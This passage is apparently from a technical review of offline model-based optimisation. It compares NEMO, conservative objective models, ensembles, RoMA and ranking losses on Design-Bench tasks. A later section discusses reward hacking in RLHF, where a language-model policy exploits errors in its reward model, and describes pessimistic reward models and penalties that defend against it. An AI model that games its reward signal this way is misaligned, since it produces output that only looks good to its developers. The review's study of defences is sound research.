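On TF Bind 8, both medians were 0.439 in every run, the same as the best score in the training data. At least half of the designs had probably not changed. A DNA sequence changes only when the continuous numbers representing it move far enough to favour a different letter, and the steps may have been too small for that. Plain gradient ascent's weak result on this task is therefore more likely due to a failure to search than to exploitation.

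Two papers from 2023 report further comparisons. Chen, Beckham and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel-mentoring for Offline Model-based Optimization*, copied earlier results only for methods that don't use gradients and ran each setting 16 times, which implies that they reran NEMO. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Importance-aware Co-teaching for Offline Model-based Optimization*, give these median scores:

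| Task | Plain gradient ascent | Average of several networks | NEMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.318 |
| Ant | 0.559 | 0.569 | 0.592 |
| D'Kitty | 0.856 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| Hopper | 0.354 | 0.386 | 0.355 |

These scores differ from the 2022 rerun, so Yuan and colleagues didn't copy them from there. NEMO has a small lead over plain gradient ascent on Ant and D'Kitty and no lead on the other two tasks. Its median on Hopper, which was well ahead in both earlier papers, is now level with gradient ascent's. An ordinary ensemble does better than NEMO on Superconductor and Hopper, slightly worse on D'Kitty and worse on Ant.

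NEMO's medians on Ant and D'Kitty are also close to the best training scores of 0.565 and 0.884 and hardly varied between runs, so its typical design may have stayed near its starting point. That would keep exploitation low, but stopping plain gradient ascent early could have the same effect.

These three papers share two authors, Can Chen and Xue Liu, and each uses NEMO as a baseline for a different new method. The 2023 papers also appeared at the same conference and may share some runs. The three papers are therefore not independent replications. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, which could make NEMO look worse than it is. The same applies to plain gradient ascent, both in these papers and in the original NEMO paper.

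### A baseline that moves more than the effect

The results of plain gradient ascent depend heavily on who runs it. Its best design on Ant scored 0.293 in the Design-Bench paper and 0.764 in the 2022 rerun, or about −100 and 360 in raw points. This difference is more than nine times NEMO's lead in the rerun. Its median design on Ant scored 0.134, 0.311 and 0.559 in the three papers with comparable figures.

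The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison. On TF Bind 8, NEMO's 0.905 is far above the rerun's 0.491 but below the 0.977 that Trabucco and colleagues got from plain gradient ascent. With their figures as the baseline, NEMO would lead on three of the seven tasks instead of six. Comparing across papers isn't fair to NEMO either, since the networks and settings differ, but it shows that well-tuned gradient ascent could remove much of NEMO's reported advantage.

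On Hopper, plain gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse when Trabucco and colleagues did not rescale the designs and scores. They used 200 steps on every task, which on Ant led the search to designs much worse than the best training design. A cautious surrogate should help most here, but these papers include no run of NEMO with the same number of steps and the same scaling.

Averaging networks helped here too. When Trabucco and colleagues maximised the mean prediction of five networks instead of the prediction of one, the best score rose from 1.035 to 1.586 on Hopper and from 0.293 to 0.445 on Ant. A fair test of NML should therefore use an ensemble as its baseline.

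The original NEMO scores aren't directly comparable with any of these, because the tasks changed. In the early version of Ant, the best training design scored 108.5 and plain gradient ascent reached 399.9, so there was little harmful exploitation for NEMO to prevent. Trabucco and colleagues later standardised how they generated the datasets, which they say is why their results differ from those in earlier papers.

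### Faults in the evaluators

Like the surrogates, the trained evaluators can be wrong on designs unlike their training data. Trabucco and colleagues compared the evaluators' ranking of held-out designs with the real ranking, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. The scores were about 0.92 for superconductors, 0.85 for GFP and 0.64 for UTR. For molecules, they chose a drug test that scored 0.71, because most others in the same database scored below 0.5. All of these scores cover only designs like those in the dataset, and an optimiser tends to move away from such designs.

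The superconductor evaluator is a random forest, which predicts by averaging the measured temperatures of training examples. It cannot predict a temperature above the highest one in its data, and its predictions become flat far from the data. It also cannot detect that a very strange material wouldn't superconduct at all.

A trained evaluator can also fail to detect when the optimiser exploits the surrogate's errors. Trabucco and colleagues train their evaluator on the full dataset, including the designs used to train the surrogate. This makes it more accurate than the surrogate, but the two can still make some of the same mistakes. If the optimiser finds a design that both overestimate, the benchmark records a success. Trabucco and colleagues accept that trained evaluators make the benchmark less realistic but argue that this is justified because nobody can run a physical experiment for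 every method.

Superconductor had a more basic problem when Fu and Levine used it. The optimiser adjusted 81 properties of a material as if they were independent, including averages over its chemical elements. But a list of property values doesn't tell a chemist which elements to combine, and there may be no material with all those values. NEMO's 127 kelvin is the predicted temperature for such a list. For this reason, Trabucco and colleagues changed the inputs to the amounts of 86 elements. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested NEMO on the new inputs, it no longer had an advantage.

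In tests by Trabucco and colleagues, eight of ten methods scored 0.864 or 0.865 on GFP. The team dropped GFP and UTR from the benchmark because neither task could distinguish between methods. In the 2022 rerun, NEMO's best design beats plain gradient ascent's on all five remaining tasks, though by only 0.005 on Superconductor. Removing the two tasks helps NEMO in the rerun but takes away one of its three clear wins in the original paper.

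The robot simulators and TF Bind 8 provide stronger evidence. TF Bind 8 has an exact evaluator, because researchers have measured every possible sequence. A simulator may not match a real robot, but it defines the true score in these tests, so an optimiser can't profit from an error that the surrogate shares with it. In the original paper, NEMO clearly won on one robot task, Hopper, and had mixed results on the other two. On Ant, its best design was slightly worse and its median slightly better. On D'Kitty, its best design was somewhat better and its median much worse.

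Even the Hopper scores contain some luck. Design-Bench runs each controller only once, so the optimiser's curse inflates the best of the 128 scores. This affects every method but favours methods whose designs vary more. For Ant and D'Kitty, the benchmark averages 16 simulations per design.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers still use this line of work. Kim and colleagues included NEMO in their 2025 review, and *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) cites both Design-Bench and RoMA. But the reruns described here date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't show how NEMO compares with methods from 2025 or 2026.

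Every comparison except the ablation also changes several things besides NML, including the number of networks, the step lengths and the amount of tuning, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of NML.

A direct test could start with two identical groups of 20 networks, trained on the same data from the same starting weights. During the search, each network in one group would train on the real data and its own imagined label for the current designs, while the other group would train on the real data alone. Both searches would start from the best training designs and use the same step length.

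The experimenter would record the predicted and true scores of every design throughout the search, and compare the two groups at equal distances from the training data, so that neither group could look better only because its designs stayed closer to that data. If NML reduces exploitation, the gap between predicted and true scores should be smaller in the NML group, and the true scores should be at least as high. TF Bind 8, Ant and D'Kitty would suit this test because their evaluators don't depend on a trained model. Hopper would also suit it if the experimenter ran each controller many times.

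## Other ways to stop the optimiser exploiting the predictor

Most alternatives to NML skip the refits and change the score, or the way the surrogate learns it, directly.

### Conservative objective models

Conservative objective models (COMs), which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, train one network to give low scores to the inputs that gradient ascent would reach. At each training step, the method takes designs from the table, moves them 50 steps uphill on the current surrogate, and reduces the loss

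½ · mean over the data of (f̂(x) − y)² + α · [mean of f̂ over the inputs reached − mean of f̂ over the data].

The first term is ordinary least squares. The bracket lowers the surrogate's predictions where the ascent ends and raises them on the training data, which keeps them from falling everywhere. The search is plain gradient ascent from the best training design. It takes 50 steps, as the ascent during training does, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

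A good value of α depends on the scale of the scores, so Trabucco and colleagues standardise the scores, set a limit τ on the bracket, and adjust α during training to keep the bracket within that limit. With their τ of 0.5 for continuous designs, 50 steps of ascent can raise the predicted score by half a standard deviation on average.

For the straight line fitted to the true curve 50 + 10x − 2x², the search starts at x = 2, where the true brightness is 62, and uses the published step length and limit. The limit cuts the line's slope from 10 to 5.6.

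| Search | Final x | Predicted brightness | True brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent, 50 steps | 4.8 | 94 | 52 |
| COMs, 50 steps | 3.6 | 66 | 60 |
| COMs, 100 steps | 5.2 | 75 | 48 |

The overestimate falls from 43 points to 6. NML hardly changes this surrogate, because 1,000 measurements leave almost no doubt about the best line. COMs help because the limit applies whether or not the data support the slope. If the true relationship were a straight line, the designer would lose about 12 points of brightness under the same limit.

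The last row shows why the number of steps matters. In a linear surrogate, ascent moves every design by a distance proportional to the weights. If the inputs it reaches are held fixed during each update, the bracketed term acts as a ridge penalty with λ = αηTN, for step length η, T steps and N training rows. A ridge penalty flattens the line but never makes it turn down. Neural networks can do better. In Trabucco and colleagues' tests, the true scores of COMs designs stayed high as the number of steps grew, while those from plain ascent peaked and then fell.

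They also prove that, with a large enough α and under strong assumptions about the network, the mean prediction at the inputs the search reaches is no higher than their mean true score. Because this bound applies only to the average, the predictor can still overestimate the one design the search returns. In the example, after 50 steps from each of the five measured values, the line's mean prediction is 55, below the true mean of 57, but the search that starts from the best measured value still ends with an overestimate.

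Across seven Design-Bench tasks, the best design scored 0.985 on average with COMs and 0.750 with plain gradient ascent. The median design averaged 0.590 with COMs and 0.464 with plain ascent. About three fifths of the gain in the best-design average comes from the Hopper task alone, judging by the reported 1.3-fold lead over the best earlier method on that task. On TF Bind 8, where plain ascent worked well, COMs scored lower, at 0.945 against 0.977.

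*Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compares 22 methods and reports a similar pattern. COMs scored 0.916 on Ant, against 0.273 for plain ascent, and also led on D'Kitty, but they were behind on Superconductor and TF Bind 8. The method thus helps mainly where plain ascent overshoots badly.

COMs need one network and no score bins. Training takes a lot of compute because each update includes 50 gradient steps on the designs, but the search then takes no more than plain gradient ascent.

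### Ensembles scored by their mean or minimum

An optimiser can maximise the lowest of an ensemble's predictions for each design, instead of their mean. This penalises disagreement, on the assumption that the networks disagree where they are wrong.

Fu and Levine's sine demonstration showed that ordinary training doesn't force the models in an ensemble to disagree far from the data. In the extreme case of linear surrogates, five least-squares lines fitted to the same table are identical, so their mean and minimum are both the ordinary prediction. If each line is fitted to its own random resample of the table, their predictions have a standard deviation of about σ√h, where h is the leverage. For the 1,000 measurements of the curved function, the lowest of five such lines would predict about 97 at x = 5.29, where a single line predicts 99 and the true value is 47.

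In Trabucco and colleagues' tests, the best design averaged 0.852 with the ensemble mean, 0.829 with the minimum and 0.750 with a single network. The median design averaged 0.528, 0.529 and 0.464 respectively. The minimum is more pessimistic than the mean but did no better, so the gain over a single network probably came from averaging out errors. In Tan and colleagues' comparison on Ant, the mean scored 0.306 and the minimum 0.282, both far below the best training design's 0.565.

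### RoMA and local smoothness

A neural network's output can change sharply between neighbouring inputs, and gradient ascent readily finds the spikes. RoMA, short for robust model adaptation, rests on the assumption that the true function is smooth. Yu and colleagues first train the network on designs with random noise δ added, under the worst small change to its weights:

minimise over θ the maximum, over weights θ̃ near θ, of the mean of (f̂(x + δ; θ̃) − y)².

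Then, before each step of the search, they adjust the weights slightly to minimise

‖∇ₓ f̂(x; θ̃)‖ + α · (f̂(x; θ̃) − previous prediction for x)².

The first term flattens the surrogate at the current design, and the second keeps its prediction there about the same. The optimiser then moves the design one step in the direction that increases the adjusted surrogate's prediction.

This removes spikes but not smooth overestimates. The adjustment can change each layer by at most 0.5% of its size, or 0.05% on some tasks. A straight-line surrogate would therefore keep at least 99.5% of its slope, and the search on the curved brightness function would go wrong almost exactly as before.

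In the original experiments, a score of 1 matches the best training design. RoMA's best design averaged 1.705, just ahead of NEMO's, and COMs' best design averaged 1.589. RoMA's median design averaged 1.103, and it was the only median above 1. In an ablation on Hopper, the robust training improved results a lot, and the adjustments during the search improved them further.

These results didn't carry over to the later tasks. Tan and colleagues give RoMA a mean rank of 18.3 out of 22, well behind plain ascent at 11.6. RoMA's scores on two DNA tasks were identical in all eight runs, which suggests that the search kept ending in the same place.

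RoMA can be tuned without true scores, which is a practical advantage. Yu and colleagues choose the largest weight change that leaves training stable, and their results held up when they extended the search from 300 to 500 steps. RoMA uses a single network, but every step of the search includes a small optimisation of the weights.

### Learning the order instead of the values

Finding the best design doesn't require knowing its exact score. If the predicted score is an increasing function of the true score, both are highest for the same design, even when the squared error is large. Tan and colleagues conclude that regression is the wrong training objective.

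They tested this with five kinds of surrogate, each trained eight times. For every surrogate, they measured the error on high-scoring designs withheld from training and compared it with the true score of the design that gradient ascent found. Across five tasks, the rank correlation between low squared error and a good final design averaged −0.10. They also measured how well each surrogate ordered the designs, using the share of the true top k that it places in its own top k, averaged over all k. This measure's correlation was better but still weak, averaging 0.26, and was slightly negative on one task.

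The method's most successful loss, ListNet, works on lists of 1,000 designs. It turns the true scores into probabilities pⱼ = exp(yⱼ)/Σ exp(yᵢ), does the same with the predictions to get p̂ⱼ, and minimises −Σ pⱼ log p̂ⱼ. Errors among the highest-scoring designs therefore count most. After training, the method rescales the outputs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that the usual step lengths still work.

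The full method had the best mean rank of the 22 compared, at 2.2, and a version with a different ranking loss came second at 2.7. The best earlier method had a mean rank of 5.9. Tan and colleagues didn't include NEMO, so their results don't show how ranking compares with NML.

The ListNet loss explains little of the full method's lead over plain ascent. When Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with ListNet in plain ascent and changed nothing else, scores rose by only 1.7% to 4.3%. On Ant the score rose from 0.273 to 0.280, while the full method reached 0.949. Search settings are a likely reason for the rest of the lead. The full method uses a step size of 0.001, while the Design-Bench recipe for plain ascent gives a step size of about 0.39 on Ant. Tan and colleagues probably used that recipe, because their plain-ascent scores are close to those in the Design-Bench paper.

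Ranking does not make a predictor cautious by itself either. The curved brightness function rises across all five measured feature values, so every line with a positive slope puts those five points in the right order. But every such line also wrongly ranks a protein at x = 5.29, whose true brightness is 47, above one at x = 2, whose true brightness is 62.

### What theory says about ranking and regression

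*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical case for ranking. It defines the ranking error as the probability that the surrogate places a near-optimal design below a clearly worse one, and bounds this error for surrogates trained by regression and by ranking. The regression bound multiplies the mean squared error by 8/γ², where γ is the smallest gap in true score between the two groups of designs, while the ranking bound has no such factor. With scores from 0 to 1 and a gap of 0.1, the factor is 800, so the regression bound is uninformative unless the mean squared error is below 0.00125.

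However, a looser upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. The comparison is also unfair, because only the ranking bound includes a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter to the optimiser. The regression bound needs a similar term, because a small error on the table is little evidence of a small error on designs unlike those in it.

The mismatch term grows with the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. An experiment on the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test function, is consistent with this. Three surrogates, two of which used ranking losses, learned from the worst 60% of a set of designs, and all three made more ranking errors further from the data.

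The same paper's remedy is to train mostly on pairs of one design from the top 20% of the table and one from the rest. This gave a mean rank of 1.6 among seven methods, compared with 2.6 for Tan and colleagues' method. But on all five tasks, the two methods' scores differed by less than the standard deviation of Tan and colleagues' score.

Qian and colleagues' guarantees for surrogates that are accurate along the optimiser's path weaken quickly as errors grow. With exact values, a greedy algorithm that picks ten items in a problem such as maximum coverage is guaranteed at least 65% of the best result. By their formula, errors of up to 5% along the path lower this to 42%, and errors of up to 20% lower it to 17%. For gradient descent on convex functions, the gradients have to be accurate, but the values don't matter. This supports the view that fitting values everywhere is wasteful, but it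 doesn't favour ranking in particular.

### Pessimistic reward models for language models

Developers who train language models on human feedback face the same problem. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with a high predicted reward. The reward model corresponds to the surrogate, and researchers call the exploitation of its errors reward hacking. The usual defence is a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and the original model, which limits how far the policy's responses can drift from the original model's.

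Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself cautious. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a reward model r to minimise

V_r(best-of-n) − V_r(reference) + β · (log loss on the human preferences).

V_r is the average reward that r gives to a policy's responses. The best-of-n policy draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest r. The reference is usually a model trained to imitate the responses in the dataset. PET has the same structure as COMs because it lowers the scores of whatever the optimiser selects, relative to ordinary responses, while still fitting the data.

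Xu and colleagues tested it on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter model. Another language model judged how often the summaries beat human ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, optimising the ordinary reward ruined the summaries, but optimising the pessimistic reward didn't, even though the policy moved about ten times as far from the reference as it did with the penalty. However, the best result was only 0.6 points above standard practice. The gain was clearer in writing positive film reviews, where the true reward is known. The pessimistic reward scored 98.3% on that task, compared with 91.8% for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty.

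With enough data, PET's best-of-n policy is also guaranteed to do nearly as well as any other best-of-n policy that the dataset covers. The guarantee assumes that the true reward belongs to the model class, which is the same assumption that fails for the straight line.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty when choosing among N sampled responses. They train a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unusual ones, so the score becomes

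reward − λ · (prediction error)².

This approach is called "caution", in contrast to exploration methods in reinforcement learning, which use the same kind of error as a bonus for novelty. Each response needs two extra forward passes, which can run in parallel.

The next table gives a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy, in percent, on three reasoning benchmarks. The first figure is the highest accuracy over all values of N, and the second is the accuracy at N = 512.

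| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that also supplied the second network's training prompts. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical response worked best. Much of the benefit there came from avoiding a bad reward model. In one published example, the penalty also penalised a response that didn't follow the required answer format, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

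The penalty depends on which features the second network predicts. With features from a randomly initialised network, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's own features. A more accurate second network also did slightly worse, because it predicted the features of unusual responses too well. The only guarantee covers a simplified linear setting. Best-of-N only selects from samples, whereas an optimiser that followed gradients could search for bad responses with a small penalty.

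Neither method uses NML, since neither refits the reward model to imagined labels. A comparison between two responses has only two possible labels, so CNML would need two refits per pair. CNML would move the predicted probability that an unfamiliar response beats a familiar one towards a half, which is the midpoint effect again.

### The structure of pessimism

Agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour often use pessimistic estimates of the value of each action, and researchers have blamed excessive pessimism for poor performance in new situations. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that the amount of pessimism may matter less than where the agent applies it.

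Weltevrede and colleagues use "structure" to mean symmetry. In their main example, a two-jointed arm has to reach a central target. It trains with its shoulder at four positions 90 degrees apart and then has to work from any angle. They prove that pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming performance from new angles, provided it is the same for rotated versions of a situation and the best action keeps a large enough lead over the others. They also construct cases in which mild pessimism that breaks the symmetry does much worse. In simulation, performance stayed close to optimal even when symmetric pessimism was larger than any achievable reward, while asymmetric pessimism did more damage as it grew.

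The theorems concern new situations rather than a search over inputs, but the basic point also applies to such a search. Subtracting 1,000 points from every design's score doesn't change which one is best, but subtracting 10 points from half of the equally good designs steers the search towards the other half.

NML can introduce this kind of bias because it is more cautious where the data is sparse. For example, a DNA sequence and its reverse complement are the same site to a protein that binds double-stranded DNA. If the table contains only one of them, a surrogate without this equivalence built in may give a confident prediction for that one and an uncertain prediction for the other. Adding the missing reverse complements to the table, with the same scores, would remove the difference. The same fix applies to COMs and ensembles.

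### Comparing the methods

When plain ascent overshoots, COMs have the best evidence among the single-network methods, and an ensemble mean is the easiest protection to add. Ranking losses take little compute, but they need a separate limit on how far the search can go. None of the guarantees below ensures that the design a search returns is as good as its predicted score.

| Method | Direction of caution | Number of models | Work per optimisation step | Guarantee |
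|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact CNML | Spread-out | One refit per label | A full refit for every label of every design | Smallest worst-case log-loss regret against the refitted model |
| NEMO | Spread-out in principle; climbs an average | 20 or 40 | One training step and one design gradient per network | None for the implemented version |
| COMs | Pessimistic | 1 | One gradient, after costly training | Mean prediction at the inputs reached is no higher than the mean truth, under strong assumptions |
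| Ensemble mean | Neither; averages out errors | Several | One gradient per network | None |
| Ensemble minimum | Pessimistic where the networks disagree | Several | One prediction per network and one gradient | None |
| RoMA | Neither; flattens the surrogate | 1 | A small optimisation of the weights, then one gradient | None |
| Ranking loss | Neither | 1 | One gradient | Bound on ranking errors that loosens with distance from the data |
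| PET | Pessimistic | 1 reward model | One reward evaluation per response, after costly fine-tuning | Close to the best policy the data cover, if the true reward is in the model class |
| Caution penalty | Pessimistic | 1 reward model and 1 small network | One reward evaluation and two more forward passes per response | Better than plain best-of-N in a simplified linear setting |
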